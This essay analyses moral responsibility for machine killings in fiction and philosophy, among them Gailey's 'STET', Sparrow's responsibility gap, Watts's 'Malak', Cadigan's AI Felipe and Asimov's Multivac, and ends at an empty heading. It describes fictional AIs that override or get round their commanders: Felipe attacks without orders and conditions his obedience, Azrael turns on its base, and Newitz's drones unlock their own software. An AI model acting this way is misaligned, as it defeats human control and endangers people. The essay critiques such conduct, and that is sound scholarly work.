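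The car had to get the missing priority from somewhere. According to Anna's paragraph, such cars rely mainly on a "cultural understanding of identity", then on scientific databases, and only third on what programmers put in. The cultural understanding comes from social media, how people type, and how their pupils respond to pictures. The databases include a list of endangered species and four wildlife acts that protect the woodpecker. The AI forms "unforeseeable connections" from all this.

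A pupil can widen because of interest, effort, alarm or darkness, so its size doesn't measure how much somebody's life is worth. People may stare at a bird because it is rare, and look away from a picture of a dead child because they can't bear it. If the car treated long looks as a sign of value, the mistake was in choosing that measure, which the viewers didn't do.

### Everyone Anna blames

Anna accuses almost everybody who comes to mind:

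- The car had a choice, she argues, so it committed murder.
- The programmers left the case out of the matrix and failed to add directives to preserve human life.
- Toyota's managers could have read about the danger before Ursula died.
- Lawmakers passed four acts for the woodpecker and none on the risk matrices of autonomous vehicles.
- The reader of the textbook has helped to train the cars by looking at things, and probably hopes to build more of them.
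- The editor may have looked longer at a woodpecker than at Ursula's picture in the news.

The charge against the editor is personal. She seems to be the mother of Ursula's best friend. Anna mentions that this mother missed the funeral, and the editor later writes that a boy called Nathan misses his playdates with Ursula.

These claims are compatible as explanations of what caused Ursula's death. She might have lived if the programmers had added a directive, if Toyota had recalled the cars, or if lawmakers had regulated the matrices. The claims are harder to combine when they are about who deserves blame.

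Anna's case against the car depends on the car having understood what it was doing. She insists that the cars are clever enough to know how much a mother loves her child. Yet she also endorses the conclusion of a researcher named Foote, based on over three million deaths, that an AI can't correctly assess the value of a human life. If it can't, the car looks more like a defective product than a murderer. One of her footnotes, which cites an article on "Autonomous Vehicular Sociopathy", suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. A sociopath may know that a mother loves her child and give the fact no weight. People disagree about whether sociopaths deserve full blame, and it is no easier to make the case for blaming a car.

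The charge against the public, "You are responsible", is the most original and the least fair. If a hundred million people had looked at the woodpecker for an average of twelve seconds, any one of them who looked away at once would have lowered the average by only about a ten-millionth of a second. This is an extreme case of the problem of many hands, and these people apparently didn't know that a car was learning from their gaze. Each has a tiny share of causal responsibility and, because blame usually requires knowledge and control, deserves hardly any blame.

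Anna's question to the editor about Ursula's picture also gets the order of events wrong. The picture was on the news because Ursula was dead, so nobody's reaction to it can have helped to kill her. Such reactions might still affect the next child, and Anna asks whether the reader thinks the deaths will end with Ursula. A student who has read her footnotes and goes on to build such cars can't plead ignorance, so her accusation fits that student much better than it fits a stranger who once looked at a bird.

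S. L. Huang raises a similar possibility in "Murder by Pixel" (2022), about a vigilante chatbot. The narrator, a journalist, wonders whether everyone whose words went into the chatbot's data bears a little of the blame. Walton, who discusses the story, warns that critics tend to fault the data because it is easier to examine than the model. In Ursula's case, blaming the public would also excuse whoever decided to collect the public's pupils.

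The lawmakers neglected cars, and their four acts, which went into the databases, may also have added to the bird's score, though they can hardly have intended that. Every legal system forbids killing children, so on any sensible reading the law protected Ursula at least as well as the woodpecker. But it protected her only as one of billions of human beings. Because the woodpecker had acts of its own, a program that looked for statutes about a particular creature would find those and miss the laws that protected her.

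That leaves the programmers and Toyota, against whom Anna has her best evidence. They would have an excuse if everything about the failure had been "unforeseeable," as the textbook puts it. Probably no engineer could have foreseen that a car would prefer this woodpecker to this child, but once Foote had published three million examples, anyone could have foreseen that a car trained this way would sometimes value a human life wrongly. His book came out in 2041, between four and seventeen months before the newspaper reported Ursula's death. That may not have been long enough to retrain every car, but it was long enough to warn people or take the cars off the road.

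As a remedy, Anna wants a directive to preserve human life, which is close to Asimov's First Law. It would have saved Ursula, because saving her would not have meant sacrificing another person. But it would not help when the car must hit one person or another, and the matrix already had entries for those cases.

### What the editor wants to cut

Most of the editor's requests are reasonable. A textbook should give citations and shouldn't normally accuse its readers of killing a child. The editor wants to cut "Including small children", the sentence with Ursula's name in it, and "You are responsible". The editor also questions the relevance of the newspaper article and of the band on the woodpecker's tail. Anna defines the technical term for the cars' judgements as "how they decide who to murder", and the editor suggests moving the definition to the glossary.

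If Anna agreed to all of it, the section would still be accurate. It would describe deaths and a training process, but leave out the dead child and the people who did the training. The editor thinks the main paragraph is fine, and in that paragraph the AI makes its connections during "the training process", with no mention of who ran it. Anna also disputes the paragraph's word for the killing, "manslaughter", which her footnote replaces with "murder". She is right that the milder word makes a choice sound like an accident, although lawyers could object that manslaughter sometimes covers deliberate killings.

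Gailey makes the editor kind. The editor asks if Anna is all right, suggests a phone call, then invites her to dinner. But these offers would also move Anna's accusations out of the book and into a private conversation, where no future engineer would come across them. In a 2019 Locus interview, reprinted in Adelaide Fan Review's *STET*, Gailey names "human accountability for failures of machine morality" as a theme and says the story is about a woman who refuses to let anyone silence her grief. Gailey also thought the subject couldn't be treated in a single layer of story. The layers let a reader see how a series of sensible edits gradually removes the blame. Machine Vision UiB likewise finds that the contrast between the emotionless text and the increasingly emotional notes brings out the real effects of decisions that only look objective.

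Anna is the only source for nearly everything, as the narrator was in "Moxon's Master". She doesn't say who was with Ursula that day. An official investigator would have asked, and Anna, who looks everywhere for culprits, may have asked herself the same question. Her last word to the editor is "STET", and Gailey leaves open whether the publisher prints the footnotes.

### How far short fiction has kept up

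In an essay in *SFRA Review*, Walton claims that science fiction has been "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect the rise of machine learning. He compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up and doesn't know it. Walton concentrates on short fiction from the previous ten years and finds that many writers are still asking whether a machine can feel or will rebel. Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), despite its title, is about robots who build a space elevator and move towards revolt. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model contains the full text of everything it has read. Real models generally don't, and Walton objects that this detail merely confirms what many readers already wrongly believe.

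Walton names exceptions, including Huang, Nancy Kress, Ken Liu and several Chinese writers, such as Chen Qiufan. In Liu's *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know*, published in Uncanny Magazine, an AI critic called WHEEP-3 scolds the people who train AIs. It complains, among other things, that they ignore the shortcuts a machine takes through its data, even when these lead away from the real goal. The Sylph's makers did something similar if they let it treat attention as a measure of worth. Walton also lists "STET" among eleven stories about life under algorithms, which he thinks deal more directly with the effects of machine learning.

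"Slow" is difficult to test. Walton interprets selected stories and doesn't count the stories about AI from those years, so there is no way to tell whether eleven is a small share. He also admits that things might change before his essay is published. Bruce Holsinger has since taken up the subject in *Culpability* (2025), a novel about a family in a self-driving car that crashes, but one novel is little evidence about short fiction.

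"Ananke" complicates Walton's explanation more than his claim. He thinks writers have trouble with machine learning because they are still responding to twentieth-century works, including two by Lem. But Lem's "Ananke", from 1971, is about a machine that absorbs a harmful priority from its trainer, so writers already had a precedent for learned values. The story isn't a forecast of today's methods, since the *Ariel*'s computer learns from one man's exercises and not from a mass of data, and Lem may have been thinking as much about rockets as about computers. *Two Faces of Mars*, a scholarly article on his Martian fiction, traces the story's pessimism to a brief period of doubt about crewed spaceflight and to early findings from the Mariner probes.

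"STET" supports one of Walton's arguments, that treating AIs as people makes their real harms harder to analyse. Gailey gets much of the technology right, including the weights, the scraped data and the connections that nobody intended, but Anna still talks about the car as a murderer who knew what it was doing. A reader can easily forgive this as grief, but writers without that excuse also struggle to avoid treating machines as people. Walton points out that even Peter Watts uses words like "hesitated" to describe the armed drone in his story "Malak", although the drone explicitly feels nothing.

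## Handing the decision to kill to weapons

An army can court-martial a soldier who shoots prisoners. In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom it could court-martial if a machine did the killing. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy troops who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft chooses to do this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned.

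### Nobody to court-martial

Sparrow's argument has six steps:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly take the blame when it kills wrongly.
2. If the weapon chooses its own targets, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer doesn't deserve the blame. He might if he had been careless, but if he warned the army that the machine could choose badly, the army accepted the risk. Once the machine acts on what it has learned, he controls it no more than parents control a grown-up child.
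4. The commander doesn't deserve it, because his orders did not settle which target the machine would choose, and he could not have predicted the choice.
5. The machine can't take the blame, because blaming something makes sense only if it can be punished, and a machine cannot suffer.
6. So nobody can fairly take the blame, and the army may not use the weapon.

If all three candidates drop out, they leave a responsibility gap.

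An objection to the step about the commander is that people can be blamed for taking a risk even when they can't predict the result. A man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but people would blame him for releasing it when he knew that. Sparrow's defenders can answer that the man took a bad risk, while a commander might take a good one. Suppose tests show that the aircraft attacks surrendering troops once in 10,000 missions, and human pilots do so once in 1,000. A commander who sends the aircraft has chosen the safer option, so he has done nothing wrong even if it attacks surrendering troops, and the responsibility gap returns.

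The same invented numbers also give a reason to doubt Sparrow's first premise. Over 10,000 missions, the pilots would commit ten massacres, each with a culprit, and the aircraft would commit one with no culprit. An army that followed Sparrow's rule would use the pilots and accept nine more massacres. It could argue that respect for its enemies requires a person to answer for their deaths, but the enemies would presumably prefer fewer massacres.

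A government could also pay compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. That would settle liability without deciding who is to blame.

The comparison with parents seems the weakest part of the argument. Unlike parents, a weapon's makers choose its goals, test it for months and sell it to an air force. More generally, the responsibility gap exists only for a narrow range of machines, those independent enough that their choices no longer belong to their makers but not capable enough to answer for themselves. Sparrow compared them to child soldiers, who make their own choices without being fully responsible for them. Whether a weapon falls within that range depends on who knew what, and who could have stopped it. Stories usually have to supply these details, which a philosopher's example can leave out.

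### The price of a civilian

*Malak* (Watts, 2010) opens with two quotations. The first, from a report on military robots, recommends building machines that behave better than human soldiers, not infallible ones. In the second, the US Department of Defense says that collateral damage is lawful if it is not excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The story then follows a machine that applies the second idea literally.

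Azrael is an unmanned aircraft on patrol over Afghanistan. It classes whatever it detects as Green (friendly), Blue (neutral) or Red (hostile). It can learn, but it isn't conscious, and Watts stresses that it would not recognise itself in a mirror. At its base, which he calls Heaven, technicians install code that gives Blue a negative value, so each civilian death, which previously had no effect on a mission's score, now lowers it.

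Suppose a target is worth 10 points and each civilian death subtracts 2 (these numbers are not from Watts). A strike then scores 4 points if Azrael predicts three civilian deaths and minus 2 if it predicts six.

For the first ten days, the result doesn't affect whether Azrael attacks. On the first mission, it attacks even though the predicted damage exceeds the value of the targets. After every strike, it compares the damage it predicted with the damage it observes and uses the difference to improve its next prediction. Three other drones with the same code share their results. Eventually the predictions come within eighteen per cent of the observed damage, and another twenty-seven engagements don't improve them. The drones have passed the test, and Azrael gains the power to refuse a strike.

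It first uses this power while chasing a vehicle that is jamming radio signals and has stopped beside a medical tent. Thirty-four people are in view, and seven are less than 120 centimetres tall, which by definition makes them vulnerable neutrals. Azrael flies past without firing and reports to Heaven. After a pause much longer than any computer would need, Heaven tells it to attack. Azrael repeats that the damage is unacceptable. Heaven overrides the refusal, and Azrael goes back and attacks.

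Azrael can attack without human approval. The usual safeguard for protecting people from a machine is a human in the loop, a person who must approve its actions before they happen. Azrael's commanders intervene only when it declines to attack. They let some refusals stand, but they never overturn a decision to fire. A machine trained by such corrections will learn that refusing is risky and attacking is safe. Azrael begins to take a fraction of a second longer before it refuses. Another drone, Marut, is caught in that delay and shot down without having fired.

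Azrael also learns to avoid screams, though nobody set out to teach it this. People normally talk at around 197 hertz, while the wounded scream at nearly 3,000. Because screams go with high civilian losses, especially in strikes that Heaven has forced through, the software comes to treat them as the sign of a failed mission. After Azrael burns out a cave from which someone has been hacking drones, it detects children screaming. It kills them in a single pass, because it already counts the badly wounded as dead and killing them will stop the noise without adding to its count of deaths.

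Azrael responds to the sound of suffering rather than to the person who suffers, so its reaction to the screams only briefly looked like the beginning of compassion. Similarly, the robot in "Liar!" counts only the immediate pain that an answer would cause.

### Why the base turns red

The last battle leaves almost none of the two or three hundred civilians in the area alive. Azrael then flies home with a small nuclear bomb. It gets there by applying rules that it has had all along:

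1. Anyone who attacks six or more Blues is Red.
2. Azrael's software can't tell attacking people from causing an attack on them, or from overriding a refusal to attack them.
3. Heaven's overrides have led to attacks on more than six Blues.
4. So Heaven is Red.

Azrael has standing orders to destroy Red targets, and the people inside a hostile building count as Red by default, as they did on its first mission with the new code. Only harm to Blues counts toward the predicted damage, and the people at the base go straight from Green to Red, so killing them adds nothing to it. There is also a precedent for destroying former friends, because Heaven changed a drone called Darda'il from Green to Red when hackers took it over, and sent Azrael to shoot it down.

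Azrael is enforcing Heaven's own classifications, so it is not rejecting the authority it used to obey, as a rebel would. Even its flight path, the detail that looks most like rebellion, is learned avoidance. Azrael stays close to the ground, where an override has never reached it, as a rat learns to avoid the corner of the cage where it gets a shock. Watts's narrator complicates this by saying that Azrael "fears" the bomb may not be enough, after insisting for most of the story that it feels nothing.

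Azrael fired the weapons, so it is also Red under its first rule, but it never applies the rule to itself.

Its second step is more than a programming error, however. A court might well agree that an officer who orders a strike after being told that the civilian losses will be unacceptable is responsible for those deaths. Azrael's mistake is to punish everyone on the base, presumably including cooks and mechanics who had no part in the overrides.

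So there is no responsibility gap in the civilians' case. Sparrow excused the commander for being unable to predict the weapon's choice, but these commanders had the figures, knew the machine had chosen not to kill the civilians, and overrode it.

The destruction of the base comes closer to what Sparrow had in mind, since nobody there expected it. But the technicians chose not to find out how Azrael reached its answers, and were satisfied if the answers were right. One of them wonders aloud what the point is if they keep overriding it. A programmer who could have looked has a weaker excuse than Sparrow's programmer, who has done his best and given a warning. The technicians could easily have added a rule that Green can never become Red, which would have saved the base but done nothing for the civilians.

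### A soldier who fires before she decides

Azrael's commanders know that they have ordered an attack, but Nandita Becker, the Canadian corporal in Watts's *Collateral* (2014, reprinted in Lightspeed in 2016), isn't sure whether she chose to attack. Implants in her brain detect a decision before she is aware of it and fire the guns mounted on her shoulders. She compares the decision to a bubble rising from the bottom of a lake, which the implants detect before it reaches the surface, where she can see it.

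One night on an atoll in Kiribati, the guns kill six people whom Becker has seen only as patches of heat. They were students making an art project about traditional fishing. The army says the system malfunctioned. Its officers tell Becker it wasn't her fault and give her a drug to help her believe them, but it doesn't work. When a journalist, Amal Sabrie, asks whether she feels that she killed them, Becker says that maybe part of her did.

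Becker belongs to none of Sparrow's three categories. She didn't design the weapon or plan the mission, and she isn't quite the machine. On a television panel, an expert explains that the implants adjust her intention to match what she would want if she had all the facts. "So it guesses," says a man from a veterans' group. If he is right, Becker never decided to shoot these people. The implants predicted a decision and acted on the prediction. She is causally responsible for the deaths and feels all the guilt, but she had no chance to stop.

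The panel's moderator suggests that Becker could still be to blame, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he didn't intend because he chose to drink first. A military lawyer replies that it depends on whether a superior officer lawfully ordered the man to drive. That seems to be a good defense of Becker, but it is a poor one for the army because it implicates whoever gave the order.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schotland, who teaches law and literature, explains why the word "malfunction" is useful to the officers. She compares the story with the rules on protecting civilians in war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and strike only targets that serve a military purpose. They must take every feasible precaution and must not cause civilian losses that are excessive for the advantage they expect. Civilian deaths within these limits are lawful collateral damage. If the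 army can present the students' deaths as an accident, it can argue that the rules don't apply at all. Even a prosecutor who treated the shooting as reckless might not know whom to charge.

Schotland cites two lawyers on this point. Nicholas Mull thinks that weapons which kill without a person's conscious approval create a responsibility gap for war crimes. Amos Guiora, who once commanded the Israeli army's school of military law, finds such weapons unacceptable because they make it harder to hold anybody accountable. Schotland also cites Charles Trumbull, who is more favourable and says that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians by leaving less room for human error.

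Schotland takes "Collateral" as a warning about removing human judgement from weapons. It is an odd example, because the weapon is attached to a human being, Becker, and acts on her judgement. But it acts too early for her to change her mind. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not obviously forbid her implants, since their makers could say that she approves every shot.

There may not even have been a malfunction. Sabrie has a dead student's recording of two short bursts of military radio from about the time of the shooting. When Becker plays the signal to herself, she switches off for between twenty and sixty-three seconds at a time, although her system is supposed to have no receiver. She suspects somebody with an interest in controlling the story. Watts doesn't confirm it, but a guest on the panel has just remarked that the defence chief couldn't have found a better poster girl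 if they had planned it. If somebody did plan it, the six deaths were murder, and the murderer used the responsibility gap to avoid blame.

### The most ethical person on the planet

The army removes Becker's guilt by destroying the part of her brain that produces it. Technicians first measure her remorse during simulated dilemmas, then destroy the tissue with seven bursts of microwaves. She doesn't have to sign anything. In a simulation afterwards, she shoots an innocent old man to save a medical team, six hundred milliseconds faster than before. A technician tells her that she is now immune to trolley problems and probably the most ethical person on the planet, then revises this to one of the thirty most ethical.

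Becker uses her new clarity to try to end the programme. She and Sabrie have talked about a man named Harris, who murdered forty people at a daycare after losing his sister to gun violence. Becker suggests that he wasn't mad, and that he may have hoped something so horrible would finally force a change in the gun laws, which would save far more than forty lives. She then kills Sabrie and seventy-three other people in a nightclub with her bare hands while her guns are in a garage, so nobody can blame the guns.

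In her sums for Harris, she puts gun deaths at twenty thousand a year. A law that prevented five per cent of them would save a thousand people a year, and make up for forty murders in about two weeks. But that assumes the law passes. If the massacre had only a one in a hundred chance of causing that, the expected saving would be ten lives a year, and it would take four years to make up for the forty deaths. Sabrie points out that no law passed. Becker replies that Harris couldn't have known that beforehand, and she is right about the method. But this reasoning can justify a massacre with a very small chance of success if the benefits last long enough, which is a good reason to distrust it.

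Her plan to make the blame unavoidable may fail as well. Any competent lawyer would argue that the army removed her conscience without her consent. That argument should shift the blame to the people who ordered the operation, but they have already blamed one massacre on faulty equipment and could blame this one on a surgical error.

In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight Peter Watts*, Watts compares Becker with the hero of a companion story, apparently Azrael in "Malak". He says the two develop in opposite directions but both end up "precisely, deterministically ethical", with a large death toll. That description fits Azrael better, because Azrael never had a wider idea of right and wrong, while Becker had one until the army took it away.

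### A daughter who wanted nobody to feel guilty

In Ken Liu's "In the Loop" (2014), Kyra also wants to spare soldiers from guilt, but for a better reason than her employer's. According to Schotland, her father flew drones by remote control and was responsible for 3,251 deaths. When Kyra was nine, he became so abusive that her mother took her away, and he later killed himself. As an adult, Kyra joins a military contractor that is trying to remove operators like him from the decision to kill.

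Her boss argues, reasonably, that people are bad at deciding from shaky video and contradictory intelligence. They shoot too early or too late, and act on hunches. His company will study recordings of past strikes, good and bad, and write software that does the same job more consistently. Civilians should be safer, and no operator will go home with a number like 3,251 in his head.

The software needs what the company calls an ethical governor to limit collateral damage, so Kyra must assign a value to every sort of person who might be near a target. Americans get the highest value, allies the next highest, and the poor and desperate less. When she hesitates, her boss tells her that war means preferring one group's lives to another's. He also approvingly cites a wartime attempt to train dogs to attack Japanese soldiers, in which the US Army used Japanese American servicemen as bait.

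Then the enemy starts to recruit children. Kyra's employer tells her to weaken the presumption against shooting them, and she does. In a busy market, a boy with a mental disability runs up to an American, probably out of curiosity, and a drone kills the boy.

A small adjustment to the drone's scoring could decide whether the boy lives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone fires at any score of 5 or more. Running at a soldier adds 7 points and being a child takes off 6, so the boy scores 1 and lives. If Kyra reduces the allowance for children to 1 point, he scores 6 and the drone fires, although it has worked correctly in both cases.

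Kyra's boss tells her that mistakes happen and she did nothing wrong. She knows better, because she can trace the death to her own change. Sparrow excused programmers whose machines have learned to make their own choices, but here a person adjusted the value and the drone only did the addition. Kyra could certainly have foreseen the death of a boy, though not this particular one, since the purpose of the change was to let drones shoot some children. The people who told her to make the change deserve at least as much blame, and a Senate investigation gives them a chance to answer for it.

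Schotland concludes that the operator should stay in the loop so that he can make careful judgements and be held accountable for them. She sees an operator's trauma as a sign that he accepts responsibility for killing. She may be right, but the father's suffering came after the deaths, and neither it nor his presence at the controls saved any of the 3,251. Feeling guilty is also different from being accountable. He suffered greatly for what he did, but as far as Schotland tells it, he never had to explain it to anyone whose family he had killed. Late in the story, Kyra notices that in all her years of mourning his pain, she has never mourned theirs.

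### Twelve strangers and five colleagues

Kyra's governor adds up points that somebody else has chosen. In Pat Cadigan's *AI and the Trolley Problem*, which Reactor published in 2018, an AI called Felipe Dos also decides for himself which problem to act on. Felipe runs an American research base in England. Without orders, he takes over a drone at a training base in the United States, flies it fifty miles and blows up a ground control station in Utah, where a pilot is flying a real mission. Four people die and two are critically injured. Felipe doesn't hide what he did, and he agrees to discuss it with Helen Matthias, the English base's specialist in machine ethics. They talk while walking around the perimeter, with Felipe speaking through a four-legged robot.

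He defends himself with the trolley problem:

1. The pilot's drone was about to support a raid on a terrorist hideout. There was a ninety per cent chance that at least a dozen noncombatants would die or suffer serious injuries.
2. Felipe could not take control of that drone. If he had disabled it, the authorities would have found another.
3. Destroying the station would kill only four or five people.
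4. It is better for fewer people to come to harm.
5. So he was right to destroy the station.

If exactly a dozen people were at risk, Felipe could expect 10.8 of them (0.9 × 12) to be killed or badly hurt, compared with six people at the station. The comparison is less clear for deaths alone, because he never says how many of the dozen would have died. If four would have died, he prevented an expected 3.6 deaths by causing at least four. Nobody can check his estimate, since the operation was classified and he tells Helen that her clearance is too low.

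His second premise also has a problem. If the authorities could have replaced one drone, they could presumably have flown the mission from another control station. Helen says it looks as if nobody will now stop the terrorists, so the attack seems to have worked for the moment. Still, "no other means" is a strong claim, and Felipe doesn't mention having tried to warn anyone.

Helen objects that Felipe killed people on his own side and that life isn't as simple as a trolley problem. She says that if the terrorists stay free, they will kill many more people than the raid would have. She also says he can't kill people just because he thinks they are about to do something wrong.

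Felipe replies "That isn't certain" to her prediction about the terrorists, and he gives much the same answer when she says that the military's actions would keep large numbers of innocent people safe. He has a point, since she gives no figures. But his own prediction was only ninety per cent likely, and uncertainty is no reason to count a danger as zero. A fair comparison would estimate both risks, and he estimates only the one that supports him. If the terrorists had a one in four chance of killing forty people, for example, stopping the raid would add ten expected deaths, and his calculation would favour letting it go ahead.

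Felipe does better against Helen's objection about killing people for what they are about to do. He points out that soldiers near the hideout were waiting to attack after the drone strike, and asks whether those soldiers weren't going to shoot other human beings. If it is wrong to kill people before they act, that counts against the raid too. Helen falls back on the difference between "our people" and the enemy. She starts to say what their people are fighting for, finds that every phrase sounds lame, and settles for saying that they want to stop others who want to kill them. Felipe replies that this isn't certain either.

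She finally orders him not to kill anyone affiliated with their side or its allies, but he will obey only if the base commander confirms the order. The order would have protected the people in the station, yet it does not protect the dozen noncombatants, even though they were the reason for the attack.

Felipe comes closer to Sparrow's gap than any other machine here. Nobody programmed him to break into other systems or told him to attack. He says he would be sorry if he could be, so punishing him would mean little. Yet when the commander asks whether they have a killer AI, Helen answers, "Not at the moment," and adds that if they ever do, they will have only themselves to blame.

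The first half of her verdict is hard to accept when four people are dead, and one reader who commented on the story for Reactor said so. The second half is the objection about the dog in the playground. She thinks, but does not say, that the researchers don't really understand what they are doing. People who know that about themselves can't excuse connecting the machine to the whole online world by saying it was unpredictable. They also had warnings. Felipe had already turned off the surveillance in the bathrooms without telling Helen, and nobody had asked what else he was leaving out.

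But "ourselves" is a broad term. It includes the commander who wants an intelligent machine for the military, the engineers who gave Felipe his access, and Helen, whose job was to notice. It also includes the woman who rode one of his robots across the grass that morning, the only person in the story whose conduct requires a formal apology.

### Drones that blame their programmers

Whereas Felipe kills to prevent a drone strike, the drones in Annalee Newitz's *Drones Don't Kill People* (Lightspeed, 2014) stop carrying out strikes. The narrator is a drone whose team spies on a professor in Istanbul in 2089 who opposes the government's war. The team passes a conversation between him and his daughter to the military, and five days later the drones are ordered to kill him and make it look like a kitchen fire. They shoot the whole family at the table, including the girl, who survives long enough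 to watch the others die.

Years later, the drones remove the locks on their own software and install a program that lets them weigh the benefit to other people. They come across the American gun lobby's old slogan, that guns don't kill people, people do. The narrator decides that it fits, and that the killers were the humans who programmed the drones: "Though we had killed, we were not the killers." Drones around the world then refuse to fight, and they march with human protesters.

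For the murders in Istanbul, this is mostly right. The locked drones could choose when and how to kill, but their software gave them no way to ask whether they should. Azrael, by contrast, could refuse, and its commanders punished it for doing so. The narrator is wrong to name only the programmers, because the order came from the military, where a person read the conversation the drones had passed on. The slogan also no longer applies to the drones once they have unlocked themselves. A drone that can refuse to shoot can't use the gun lobby's excuse for guns. The narrator seems partly aware of this, because it keeps the video of the family and runs through what it might have done instead.

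### What approval amounts to

In practice, having a human in the loop means less than most of these stories assume. Schotland distinguishes a person who must approve each attack from one who is "on the loop" and can only interrupt it. People on the loop often have to act very quickly, and they tend to trust the software. The American directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every shot. In the war in Ukraine, some operators pick a target on a screen and let the drone fly the last stretch alone when jamming cuts the radio link. Azrael's commanders had time to read its report and argue with it, but a real operator in 2026 may have only a few seconds before the picture disappears, and will still be recorded as having approved the attack.

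## Human choices hidden behind a machine

Isaac Asimov, Gordon R. Dickson and Arthur C. Clarke each wrote about a case in which a machine is credited with choices that people made. This is the reverse of a drone strike in which an operator may be credited with a decision he barely made. The people who made the choices are easy to identify in one of the stories and harder to identify in another, while identifying them in Clarke's takes two novels.

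### Why nobody steps forward

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where many officials contribute to each policy. He thought that blaming either whoever is in charge or the whole organisation distorts responsibility. The minister may have had no way to prevent the harm, and blaming everyone equally treats a clerk who forged a document as no worse than one who did nothing wrong.

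Thompson preferred to apply the usual conditions of cause, knowledge and freedom to each individual separately. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) explains why three common excuses often fail. "Somebody else would have done it" can't be a good excuse, because everyone could use it and then nobody would be responsible. "I didn't know" fails if an official should have expected mistakes of that kind, even if he couldn't have foreseen the particular one. "I had no choice" usually means that the official disliked his options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship, still makes a choice.

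Even after all the excuses have been examined, the harm may still be far greater than anything individuals can fairly answer for. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it.

The usual example involving a computer is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. Any of these failings might have been harmless without the others. Responsibility seems divided here rather than absent, since the people who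 skimped on testing can answer for that.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it less likely that anyone will step forward to answer for a harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, return to the four barriers she described:

- Many hands. Several teams write a program, it depends on programs by other companies, and all of it runs on hardware that may also be faulty.
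- Bugs. Programmers present errors as a natural hazard, like bad weather, for which nobody is to blame.
- The computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine and stop looking.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility for the damage.

Computers make plausible scapegoats because they now do jobs that people used to do and answer for. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions.

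Many hands can defeat an honest investigator, while a scapegoat saves a lazy one some work. The two go well together, because an organisation with forty possible culprits and one computer will find it easiest to name the computer. (It may also name the nearest human operator, who then serves as a moral crumple zone.)

Cooper and colleagues also ask to whom people must answer. They borrow the idea of a forum from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A forum is a person or body entitled to demand an explanation and judge it, such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist, so a culprit who confesses where no forum can hear him has not really answered for what he did.

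### The machine that did not win the war

Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" is a five-page story in the October 1961 *Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, according to Holford's listing. Earth has just defeated the Denebians after a long war, and the public credits Multivac, a giant computer that supposedly planned the victory. Three men who worked with it have left the celebrations to talk in private.

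John Henderson, the chief programmer, confesses first. His job was to supply Multivac with data, but during the second half of the war the figures on production, manpower and resources became worthless because the people who reported them were protecting their careers. Henderson felt he couldn't tell anyone, because morale depended on faith in Multivac and he expected his superiors to disbelieve and replace him. So he corrected the figures by intuition. At first he changed only the obvious impossibilities, but by the end he was making up whatever data he needed.

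Max Jablonsky, who interpreted Multivac's output, smiles at this. He had received three reports that somebody was using part of the computer without permission, but he ignored them because he knew the machine wasn't working properly anyway. His best technicians had gone to other war work and he couldn't trust the new components, so he adjusted the results, also by intuition.

Lamar Swift, the head of the government, had to act on those results. He says they were a "manmade interpretation of manmade data", but he had never relied on them much. He made his hardest decisions by tossing a coin, which he describes as a much older and simpler computing device.

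Each confession reduces the importance of the one before. After the first, Henderson seems to have won the war by guessing well. After the second, his guesses seem to have gone into a broken machine, and after the third, it hardly seems to matter what the machine produced. If Swift had spoken first, the other two would have been an anticlimax.

Thompson's usual test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's action. When Swift tossed a coin, what Henderson typed made no difference to whether the attack went ahead, so by that test Henderson didn't cause the outcome. But Thompson recommends describing outcomes more precisely, and doing so shows that the three men are responsible for different things. Henderson and Jablonsky certainly caused Swift, the head of the government, to receive invented reports for years. Those reports may also have guided his easier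 decisions, since he mentions using the coin only for the hard ones.

Tossing a coin can be reasonable when two plans look equally likely to work, since it does as well as a committee and takes less time. But if one plan really has a 70 per cent chance of success and the other 40 per cent, a coin toss gives Swift an average chance of 55 per cent, 15 points lower than if he knew which plan was better. With honest data and a working computer, he might have known. The greater fault therefore seems to lie with the officials who falsified the figures before Henderson saw them, none of whom Asimov names.

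Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’* (2023) argues that trusting the coin and trusting Multivac are both ways to avoid personal responsibility. That is right about Swift's motive, since he praises the coin for lifting "the load of decision" from an executive's shoulders. But the coin only spares him from choosing. If Earth had lost, he could hardly have blamed the coin in court, but he could have blamed Multivac by saying it had recommended the attack.

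The story shows guilt and an urge to confess, according to Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s The Machine That Won the War* (2021). The guilt seems mild, because Swift is mostly relieved to learn he was right to doubt.

All three men also wait to confess until victory has made it safe, and they confess only to one another, so everyone who hears the confessions is an accomplice. None of them suggests telling the public.

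Henderson thought faith in Multivac was useful, and it probably did help morale. Such faith can also stop people from speaking up. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an advanced automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they didn't dispute the cruiser's identification because their captains assumed its system gave it information they lacked.

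### A book club and a death sentence

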